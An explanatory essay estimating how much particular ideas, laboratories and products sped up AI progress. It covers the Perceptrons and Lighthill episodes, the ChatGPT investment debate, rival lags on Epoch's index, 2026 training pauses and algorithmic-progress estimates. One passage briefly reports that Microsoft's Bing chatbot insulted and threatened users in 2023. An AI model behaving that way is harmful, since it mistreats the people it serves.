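In reasoning training, a language model practices on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model writes out a long solution before it answers, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent model of this type, in September 2024. The company published only a general description of the method.

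The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with a paper explaining its method, about four months after o1. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, published a similar model the same week. The two companies probably worked independently of each other, but both already knew from o1 that long reasoning improved results and that reinforcement learning could produce it, the two facts a competitor most needs.

Without OpenAI, the world would therefore have waited at least four months longer, though perhaps not much more than that. Researchers at Stanford and Google had trained a model on its own successful reasoning in 2022, and DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning to mathematics problems by February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared.

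All the short gaps in this history come from a period when many people were working on neural networks. Twice in the twentieth century, much of the research on neural networks stopped.

### The retreat after *Perceptrons*

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting a single layer of connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do.

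The best-known example, which researchers had discussed since at least 1961, is the exclusive-or. The machine should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose it fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so both weights must exceed t. Their sum then exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the machine wrongly fires when both inputs are on. No choice of weights avoids this. A middle layer solves the problem, but nobody knew a reliable way to train one.

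The usual story is that the book stopped neural-network research for more than a decade. Minsky encouraged this story in 1981 when he said that ten years had passed without another significant paper on the subject. Papert (1988) compared the story to a fairy tale.

Olazaran dates the crisis to the mid-1960s, before the book came out. The three main American groups had all tried to train networks with more than one adjustable layer, without much success. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford moved to antennas and signal filters, where its methods worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to robotics when its money ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on, but his main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, typically had $40,000–50,000 for a project. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt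 died in a boating accident in 1971.

The retreat from neural networks is a poor natural experiment. Researchers left partly because they were stuck, and they might have stayed stuck if they had continued. The dismissals of physicists in Nazi Germany, by contrast, had nothing to do with how well the physics was going. The retreat was also incomplete. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, and Stephen Grossberg in the United States all worked on neural networks during the 1970s, though far from the main centres of AI.

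Werbos's experience is the best evidence that the retreat delayed progress. He told Olazaran that he took his idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and that Minsky called it unpromising. In 1972 he wrote a 20-page paper on using it to train a multilayer perceptron. His thesis committee thought this too slight for a doctorate, so he applied the method to political forecasting. In 1981 he proposed a neural-network project at MIT, again without success. Werbos felt overlooked, which may have affected his memories, but Minsky also recalled the meeting and the idea without being prompted. If Werbos had been better received, researchers might have started using backpropagation 10 to 14 years sooner.

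### Were the computers good enough?

Minsky's defence was that computers in 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive", since backpropagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions. Papert, by contrast, said researchers could have run the famous demonstrations of the 1980s in 1970 "with ease", but he was also playing down backpropagation. He argued that the demonstrations solved toy problems and proved little about large ones.

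Some arithmetic suggests that both were right. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated in 1987 that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 10^(16/5), or about 1,600, between 1970 and 1986. A demonstration that used $10 of computer time in 1986 would have cost about $16,000 in 1970, which a well-funded laboratory could have paid.

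A useful network would have been much harder to train in 1970. LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits took three days to train on a workstation. By the same estimate, that much calculation in 1970 would have cost as much as about 50 years of the workstation's time. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a history posted on LessWrong, gives a reason why special hardware would not have helped. Early computers saved money by reusing one small arithmetic circuit for everything, while a parallel neural machine needs many circuits, and each was expensive then.

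Olazaran gives more weight to alliances and funding. He points out that symbolic AI laboratories controlled much of the access to computers, so neural-network researchers lacked machines partly because of sponsors' decisions. This is fair, but his approach leads him away from the hardware explanation. His school of sociology treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of the controversy's ending, and so rules it out as the cause. One of his own witnesses, Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought that Rosenblatt had lived in the wrong period and that more money would not have changed much.

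So the retreat may have delayed backpropagation by over a decade but modern AI by far less. The latest-input rule implies that AlexNet could not have arrived before 2010, even if everybody had known how to train it in 1970. The remaining loss is the practical experience a larger field would have gathered in the meantime. That experience might have saved a year or two after 2010, though this is a guess.

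### The Lighthill report

The British case looks more like a government pause. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. The computer scientist John McCarthy notes in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the field. In his report, published in 1973, Lighthill supported work on automation and on simulating the brain but strongly criticised basic research in robotics and language.

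Funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly", according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Williams (2024) records that by 1979 Edinburgh's AI department, one of the most important in the country, had only four academic staff. An introduction to the archived *Lighthill 1973 Report* says that the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, until a meeting in September 1982 led to new government support. That support came through the Alvey Programme, a £350 million effort by industry and universities, according to the University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018). Japan had forced the change by announcing a ten-year, $850 million computing project in October 1981, to which the United States also reacted.

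The cut came at least partly from within the scientific debate. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered Lighthill at the start of his supposedly independent review. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticism to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.

Lighthill also argued that in proving theorems, the number of possibilities grows so fast that it cancels out gains in computing power. If a program faces ten choices at every step, a computer ten times faster can look only one step further ahead. Another decade of generous funding for such methods would have achieved little.

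Britain therefore lost about nine years of growth in its AI research. The world lost much less, because American laboratories kept going and British researchers could read their papers and use their programs when funding returned. The cuts also largely missed the line of work that led to deep learning. As Olazaran notes, Lighthill gave brain-related computing as much attention as symbolic AI and thought it could succeed in close contact with psychology and neurobiology. Hinton wrote his thesis in Britain during these years. If the report harmed neural-network research, it did so mainly by leaving few jobs for people like Hinton, who continued his career in the United States.

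### Could another method have led?

A later retreat from neural networks came closer to when the hardware was ready, and it makes a better case for contingency. In the 1990s many researchers turned to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest gap between them. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* quotes an interview in which Hinton recalled that these machines beat backpropagation at reading handwritten digits, the task that had best shown its abilities, and that the field then lost interest in neural networks.

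By the early 2000s only a few laboratories still worked mainly on deep networks, including those of Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Bengio in Montreal and Schmidhuber in Switzerland. From 2004 a small Canadian programme helped fund some of this work. If these groups had given up, the literature would have survived, but there might have been nobody ready to combine GPUs with ImageNet in 2012. Speech engineers at large companies could have taken their place, though Hinton's students helped introduce them to deep networks too. A delay of several years is plausible.

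A delay of decades is harder to defend, because rival methods had limits too. The computation needed to train a support vector machine by standard methods grows at least with the square of the number of examples, so ten times the data takes at least a hundred times the computation. As the web supplied more data, researchers would have had more reason to look for other methods.

A neglected method can also advance very fast once people take it seriously. OpenAI's first GPT model appeared in 2018 to little public notice, and by 2025 language models were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. AlexNet had 60 million parameters in 2012, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019. Money, chips and software used for one method partly carry over to the next, so the next should take less time to develop.

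However, these examples were chosen in hindsight from ideas that succeeded, and the result depends on the starting date. For backpropagation, 42 years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and AlexNet. The seven-year figure covers only the time after someone has shown that a method works and sponsors believe it. The wait before that is longer and less predictable, and losing particular people could matter most then, because an idea may have only a handful of supporters.

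The confidence ratings in the table are judgements of how likely it is that another group would have produced the idea, or a good substitute, within five years of its actual date.

| Idea | Discoverers compared | Gap | Independent? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Parker and LeCun, 1985; Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | 1 year (16 from Linnainmaa) | Apparently, though Werbos doubted it | High |
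| Convolutional networks on GPUs | Cireşan's group, 2011; AlexNet, 2012 | 14 months | Partly; AlexNet's creators knew of the Swiss work | High |
| Attention | Bahdanau's group, then Facebook and DeepMind, 2014 | Under 2 months | Yes | High |
| Transformer | Facebook's convolutional system, then Google's transformer, 2017 | 1 month | Yes for dropping recurrence; both built on attention | Medium for the design, high for a workable substitute |
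| Scaling laws | Hestness's group, 2017; Kaplan's group, 2020 | 2 years | No; the second paper cites the first | High |
| Reasoning training | OpenAI's o1, 2024; DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 4 months | No; DeepSeek followed a released product | Medium to high |

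## How much sooner did particular laboratories make things happen?

Most of the main ideas in deep learning had a second discoverer within a few years. But a laboratory also raises money, recruits people and decides when to release a product, and a rival with the same idea might do none of that for years.

The dispute is mainly about three companies. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in 2015, partly because its founders did not want Google to control AGI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders of all three took AGI seriously when most researchers did not, and many of these founders worried about its dangers.

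Some of that worry came from the rationality community, a loose network of people who write online about reasoning and AI risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's best-known writer, had helped DeepMind get funding and had influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Some members now fear that their warnings brought AGI closer.

OpenAI might not have existed without DeepMind, and Anthropic would not have existed without OpenAI. Removing DeepMind in 2010 is therefore a much larger change than closing any one of the three companies today.

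### Was ChatGPT worth $10 billion?

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later, faster growth than any earlier consumer app. OpenAI had trained it partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer.

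Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped develop RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021. In early 2023 he defended this work against the criticism that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He offered what he called wild guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days.

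Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum for such discussions, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT's effect equalled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. When Christiano objected, Habryka explained the figure in steps:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was perhaps $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally.
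2. That total could easily vary by about 50% from year to year, or $100–250 billion.
3. About half of the variation, $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded.
4. ChatGPT needed to explain only 8–20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion.

Christiano had been thinking of a much smaller total. He accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by $10 billion, or 2–5% on Habryka's broad definition. But he thought such an increase would bring AGI forward by only one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted a single year.

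A simple formula gives similar numbers. If investment rises by a share s for T years, AGI arrives sooner by roughly

weeks = 52 × s × T × λ

where λ is the percentage gain in the speed of progress from 1% more money. It is below 1 if extra money brings diminishing returns. With λ = 0.4, an illustrative value, an increase of 2–5% for one year saves about 0.4 to 1 week, and the same increase for two years saves about 0.8 to 2 weeks.

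Christiano estimated that, overall, AGI would come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka thought the new investment was three to five times as harmful per dollar as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much fiercer, which raised his average further.

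The two men started far apart, but their final estimates differ by a few months at most. Both figures are guesses, and Christiano said he had not thought about his for long. They also cover only one product's release, so they do not show how much OpenAI as a whole changed the date.

### Who gets the credit?

Christiano's deeper objection was that if each cause of the investment boom gets credit for a huge effect, the effects add up to far more than the variation they are supposed to explain. The boom also depended on GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, good chips and Google's early reluctance to build very large language models.

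He later corrected part of this argument in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances add, rather than their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each change it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². So a single product could have a $10 billion effect and still leave room for the other causes.

They also disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it much easier to try, and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. They would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, less than four months after ChatGPT's.

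Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which went public in February 2023 and soon became notorious for insulting and threatening users. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if so, the alternative to RLHF was a product nobody could sell. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since some older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Bing did. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the example is weak evidence for either side.

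Habryka also said that no other laboratory had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. That was not quite right, because DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind and helped to build Sparrow. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all got the technique partly from the same small group, so their having it is poor evidence that outsiders would have found it soon.

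### Months, years or decades

Other members of the same community have made much larger estimates, though not all of them measure the same thing.

| What is removed | What comes later | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks (Christiano); 8–16 weeks (Habryka) |
| OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Similar releases by Google and others | About 6 months |
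| OpenAI's bets on large models and RLHF | A system like ChatGPT | 3–7 years |
| The rationality community's influence on the laboratories | AGI | Under 4 years, about 5 years, or 10–40 years, according to different people |

The person who estimated three to seven years argued that few organisations could have tried what OpenAI did after GPT-2, its 2019 model, and that fewer still would have. He called the range an eyeballed guess.

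The sizes of other companies' models suggest a shorter gap. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. Nvidia trained a language model with 8.3 billion later in 2019, Google one with 11 billion, and Microsoft one with 17 billion by February 2020. At that rate, about elevenfold in a year, another company would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in early 2021, roughly nine months after OpenAI. That estimate is too short if GPT-2 prompted those projects, or if the other companies would have stopped when a single training run began to cost millions of dollars. Building a large model also didn't mean releasing a product. Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't release it to the public, then released a competitor to ChatGPT in March 2023.

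Some of these capabilities therefore existed outside OpenAI before ChatGPT. OpenAI may mainly have led companies to release them and investors to fund further development.

The estimates of a decade or more are the hardest to defend. One participant, who thought the community had caused real harm, gave only a 3% chance that it had brought AGI forward by over ten years, because chips would have become so cheap within a decade that somebody would have tried large models anyway. Another pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Demis Hassabis and other leading researchers would have worked on AI without the community's encouragement. A third argued that even if the laboratories had given the field a ten-year head start, a world without them would have reached AGI less than four years after ours, because it would have started with far better chips.

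### Does computing power or insight set the date?

The person who made the three-to-seven-year estimate also proposed two imaginary worlds, which explain much of the disagreement. In the first, computing power is the only limit, and AGI arrives when chips become cheap enough. Releasing a product like ChatGPT early brings the intermediate steps forward but leaves the final date unchanged. In the second, insight is the only limit. AGI requires a series of steps, such as inventing the transformer or discovering that large models work, and a laboratory that takes one early brings every later step forward too.

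According to the latest-input rule from the history of earlier technologies, AGI cannot arrive before both the chips and the ideas are ready. This rule covers both worlds and the cases between them. Suppose the chips will be ready in 2032 and one laboratory makes the ideas ready two years sooner. The dates below are invented.

| Ideas ready without the laboratory | Ideas ready with it | AGI without the laboratory | AGI with it | Years gained |
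|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2029 | 2032 | 2032 | 0 |
| 2033 | 2031 | 2033 | 2032 | 1 |
| 2036 | 2034 | 2036 | 2034 | 2 |

In every row, the laboratory makes the ideas ready two years sooner. AGI comes the full two years sooner only if the chips are ready before the ideas even with the laboratory, and no sooner if the chips would have been ready last even without it.

The writer who described the two worlds acknowledged that neither is realistic, because better methods can make up for less computing power and vice versa. He thought the real world was closer to the one limited by insight. Another writer made a similar case using the transformer as his example. Without it, he argued, OpenAI would have spent about $10 million on a large recurrent network, seen little benefit and given up, and nobody else would have tried. He noted that no rival design had appeared independently since then.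 This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people had little reason to look for a substitute once they had the transformer.

The compute-limited case also leaves out AI companies' effect on how much computing power is available. The amount used for training depends on spending as well as the price of chips, and ChatGPT led companies to spend more. A popular product can therefore bring AGI forward even where computing power is the only limit.

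The growth rates used earlier allow a rough estimate. Effective compute grew about tenfold a year, of which spending contributed a factor of about 2.2. If a company makes the whole rise in spending happen six months sooner, without changing methods or chip prices, effective compute is 2.2^0.5, or about 1.5, times as large at any later date. At tenfold annual growth, that equals about two months of progress. If the rise happens three to seven years sooner, the gain is about one to two and a half years. So even if the large estimates for OpenAI are correct for ChatGPT-like systems, the effect through spending alone would bring AGI forward by only about a third as much. The effect would be larger if the extra computing power also helped researchers find better methods, and smaller if investors lost patience sooner.

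### A quieter history

David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, has written an alternative history in which nobody worried about AGI and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. In it, AlexNet still wins the ImageNet contest. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the research, and work on translation still produces the transformer. Cloud companies sell language models as dull office software, and few people think of them as a step towards general intelligence.

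Large-scale training begins years later than it did in reality. By then chips are so much better that a model as large as GPT-4 costs a few million dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more. Companies have already connected weaker models to their business systems, so they start using each new model almost at once. By 2027 spending on models reaches billions of dollars, and AI has largely caught up with a forecast of rapid progress made in our world. The arrival date of artificial general intelligence hardly changes, even though the intermediate steps come years later.

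Manheim says this is a story, not evidence. He wrote it mainly to challenge the assumption that a world without these laboratories would have had more time to make AI safe. But it does show how the laboratories could have changed the intermediate dates a lot and the final one very little.

However, the catch-up depends partly on luck. In the story, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms after trouble with supplies and regulators. Chip production can then grow much faster than it has in reality. Removing three AI laboratories doesn't make this licensing more likely. Without it, and without years of demand from AI companies, chips might have been scarcer in 2027 than they are in our world, and the catch-up would have taken longer.

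### How far behind are the rivals?

These histories are about laboratories that were unusual when they began. Today several companies build similar models, and we can measure how far apart they are.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. That count runs from February 2024 to about the end of June 2026, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding in early July.

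The seven-week figure comes from counting models, and a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one, so losing a leading laboratory would not necessarily delay the frontier by seven weeks. Epoch AI's list of record-holders from September 2024 begins with o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro, all from OpenAI except Gemini. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, giving Anthropic its first lead since June 2024, ProPakistani reported.

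Many of the leads are also too small to mean much. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 156 to 167. A different choice of tests could have reversed the order.

A more direct method is to remove one company's models from the data and see how far the highest score falls. In Epoch's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6. The highest score had been rising by 14 points a year, so without OpenAI's models the frontier that month would have been at most about ten weeks behind, assuming that Google would have done just as well without OpenAI.

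Open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download, are further behind. From January to late May 2026 they trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. That figure is generous to open models, because Epoch counts one as having caught up unless the older closed model's lead is statistically significant. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap is six months. The average difference of 8 points implies a similar gap, about seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies do not always release their best models, so the true gap may be larger.

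Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Every model that led Epoch's index in that period was American. If all the leading American laboratories closed, the world would at first be set back about seven months, to the level of the best Chinese models. Any delay beyond that would depend on how fast the Chinese models improved.

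### Followers have someone to follow

All these lags occurred in a world where the leaders existed. A follower knows which methods work, so it can skip many failed experiments. It can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and use its products. It can also train on answers from the leader's model, which is called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. Investors may fund the follower only because the leader has shown that there is money to be made.

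Remove the leader, and the follower loses some of that help. Let Y be the number of years the leader would have needed to reach some milestone, L the follower's lag in years, and r the follower's speed without the leader, as a fraction of the leader's speed. Then

delay = (Y + L) / r − Y

Suppose the milestone is three years away and the follower is four months behind.

| Follower's speed without the leader | Delay |
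|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months |
| 90% | 8 months |
| 75% | 17 months |
| 50% | 44 months |

The measured lag equals the delay only in the first row, where the follower learned nothing from the leader. If the follower would have been 10% slower without the leader, the delay is twice the measured lag. Nobody has measured r, and it must depend on who is following. Google, with its own chips and research staff, would probably lose less speed without OpenAI than a small company that mostly reproduces published work.

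The lag can also mislead in the other direction. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, its researchers would look for other jobs and its customers for other suppliers, and other companies could use its data centres. That could raise r above 100% for some rivals. A company might also be behind by choice, because copying is cheaper than leading. Some companies that now copy might pay for original research if nobody else did it.

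Closing one laboratory now seems more likely to delay AGI by a few months than by years, because several strong competitors are already doing the same kind of work. A longer delay is more plausible for a closure in 2015 or 2019, when few companies were trying to build AGI and most investors had no example to copy.

### What can the 2026 pauses tell us?

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 were small experiments in removing part of a laboratory's work. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of its next model, but for at least six weeks.

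Both periods are too short to see on Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points and six weeks is about 1.6, while the uncertainty range for a single leading model is more than 11 points wide. Anthropic's postponement is nearly as long as the median model's time in first place, so it could keep the company from reaching first place, but so could random variation between models.

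Rivals' releases during the pauses are also weak evidence of whether they benefited. Companies finish training a model some time before they release it, so anything rivals released during OpenAI's 11-day pause was already well advanced when the pause began. To see whether they took advantage of it, we would have to look at their releases several months later, and by then many other things would have changed.

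OpenAI's 11-day pause would have delayed AGI by the full 11 days only if it had stopped all of OpenAI's progress and every other company had depended completely on OpenAI. Neither condition held, so the real delay was shorter. For Anthropic, Lifland's estimate of two or three days is about 5–7% of the six weeks. At the same proportion, OpenAI's pause would have delayed AGI by less than a day. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's pause covered more kinds of training and came without notice, so staff could not plan other work.

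A longer pause at one company would test replaceability better, but still imperfectly, because rivals would keep everything they had learned from that company and its staff would still be there when training resumed.

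## If machine-learning knowledge vanished but the chips remained, how long would recovery take?

Suppose every result and skill of machine learning disappeared, while the data centres, the web, the money and the rest of science stayed as they were. Recovery time is how long researchers would take to develop methods as good as the ones they lost. This differs from the delay to AGI, which also depends on chips and investment.

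### What could disappear

Machine-learning knowledge exists in several forms, and people could use some of them to restore others. The table gives a recovery time for each form, assuming only that form is lost. The times are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| What vanishes | What people could rebuild it from | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Code, models and memory | Weeks to months |
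| Code | Papers, models and memory | A few months to a year |
| Trained models | Code, data and skill | Up to a year, mostly for new training runs |
| Working skill | Papers, code and models | One to three years |

Losing only the papers would do little harm, because code usually describes a method more exactly than the paper does. Losing only the code would be worse, because although researchers could rewrite a simple training program in days, the software that uses thousands of chips efficiently at once took years to tune. Lost skill would take the longest to recover, as it did in weapons design, although newcomers could run the old programs and see what happened when they changed something.

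A single surviving model would help a great deal. A chatbot could explain how transformers work, because its training text included many of the papers. Researchers could also use its answers to train new models.

The knowledge that the approach works can't vanish while any of the rest survives, since a working chatbot proves it. Once everything else is gone, remembering that it works affects how long recovery takes. Recovery therefore needs separate estimates for an erasure that leaves this memory and a strict one that removes it, along with everything chatbots have written on the web.

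### How much were the methods worth?

One way to measure the loss is to ask how much extra computing power would make up for it. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is

gain = C_old / C_new

where C_old and C_new are the training compute that the old and new methods need for the same performance.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the gain from better methods using data on about 230 published language models. The paper fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, the amount of text it learned from and its publication date. It credited better methods with any improvement in later models that their size and data couldn't explain. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

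That trend compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Gundlach and others later gave 2012 as the start of the 22,000-fold gain and compared it with a ten-million-fold rise in compute.

Nobody has directly observed a gain of 22,000. Ho and his co-authors warn that their data contain no gain of even 10,000, and that their method can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text.

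Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the gain by experiment. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern part at a time with an older one, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most parts made little difference. A better way of keeping signals between layers at a steady size reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.9, a better rule for adjusting the weights by 1.7, and a better way of encoding word order by 1.4. New schedules for how fast the model learns made almost no difference.

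The gains also didn't multiply. Judging by the separate tests, replacing four parts at once should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the actual reduction was only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and his co-authors compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run much worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers would therefore exaggerate what an erasure would destroy.

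They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that was standard for language before 2017. At small scale, the total gain was 7.9-fold. When they added estimates from other papers for the parts they couldn't test, it rose to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

### Why the gain grows with scale

The missing factor could come from methods that help large models more than small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

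error above the minimum = k × C^(−α)

A larger α means that error falls faster as compute grows. The estimated α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for an early-style transformer. For the two errors to stay equal, the LSTM's compute must grow as C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33, where C is the transformer's compute. The transformer's gain in compute efficiency therefore grows as C^0.33 and roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

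With their fitted constants, the transformer's gain over the LSTM is a factor of about 14 at 10^16 FLOP, 280 at 10^20 and 1,300 at 10^22. This growth with compute also explains why estimates of the gain differ so much. Ho and colleagues put it at about 7, while Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts it at 10–50 for large models.

At the scale typical of notable models in 2023, the reconstructed total is about 3,360:

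| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's scaling rules to DeepMind's corrected ones | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The other changes that Gundlach and his co-authors tested produced a combined gain of less than tenfold.

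The total is much less certain than the shares. Gundlach and his co-authors ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs and extrapolated the curves to models trained with many thousands of times more compute. Changing the difference between the two values of α by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860. That range includes 22,000, so the study doesn't refute the earlier estimate. The two changes remain the largest part of the total throughout the range.

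Sanderson, Foley and colleagues found the same pattern with other methods in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each for 50,000 steps. Sparse attention, in which the model compares each word with only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52 in the smaller model, so it nearly doubled the compute needed. In the larger model the gain was 0.96, almost break-even. A combination of three methods that they expected to help equally at every size had a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but 1.8 in the larger. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results suggest that small tests can either understate or overstate how much a method helps larger models.

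After an erasure, a researcher with a few chips could therefore try something like a transformer, see a modest improvement and move on. The surviving data centres would allow a large test immediately, which wasn't possible when people first tried most of these ideas. But somebody would have to pay for that test after the method had looked unremarkable in small ones.

### Why do estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year?

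The estimates of Ho and Gundlach are about 3-fold and 2.1-fold a year. Other estimates are much higher or lower. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Anson Ho reviews such estimates, including his own, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year and an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

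At the low end, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with each year's published recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, and found that the two together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that, apart from the transformer itself, the core learning method has improved by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 1.3-fold a year.

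The last column of the table converts each rate into growth in computing power, assuming that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years of compute growth equal to one year of better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning method since 2018, without the transformer | About 1.3 | 0.2 |
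| Patel and Han | Small models and their data, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 0.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI | All training, recent years | 10 | 1.6 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2.0–2.9 |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from what they count. The low estimates cover only pretraining, while the high ones include at least some later training, such as the reasoning training that began in 2024. Some also count better data. Patel and Han found a gain of 12.0 from six years of better text collections and only 3.7 from better model recipes. They add that the recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't show.

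The 60-fold figure measures how quickly later models match what an earlier model could already do. Those later models can train on answers from stronger models. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed only 3% of the compute. After an erasure there would be no stronger model to learn from, so catch-up rates are a poor guide to how long recovery would take.

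The result also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Suppose a company trains ever larger transformers and never changes its methods. Its efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but it doesn't improve at all when measured against ordinary transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this its main objection to the 3-fold figure.

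Finally, there is little data. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4 came out, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that rate would improve compute efficiency by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Parker Whitfill also points out that the 2024 estimate treats all laboratories as equally good at any date, which could make it up to nine times too fast.

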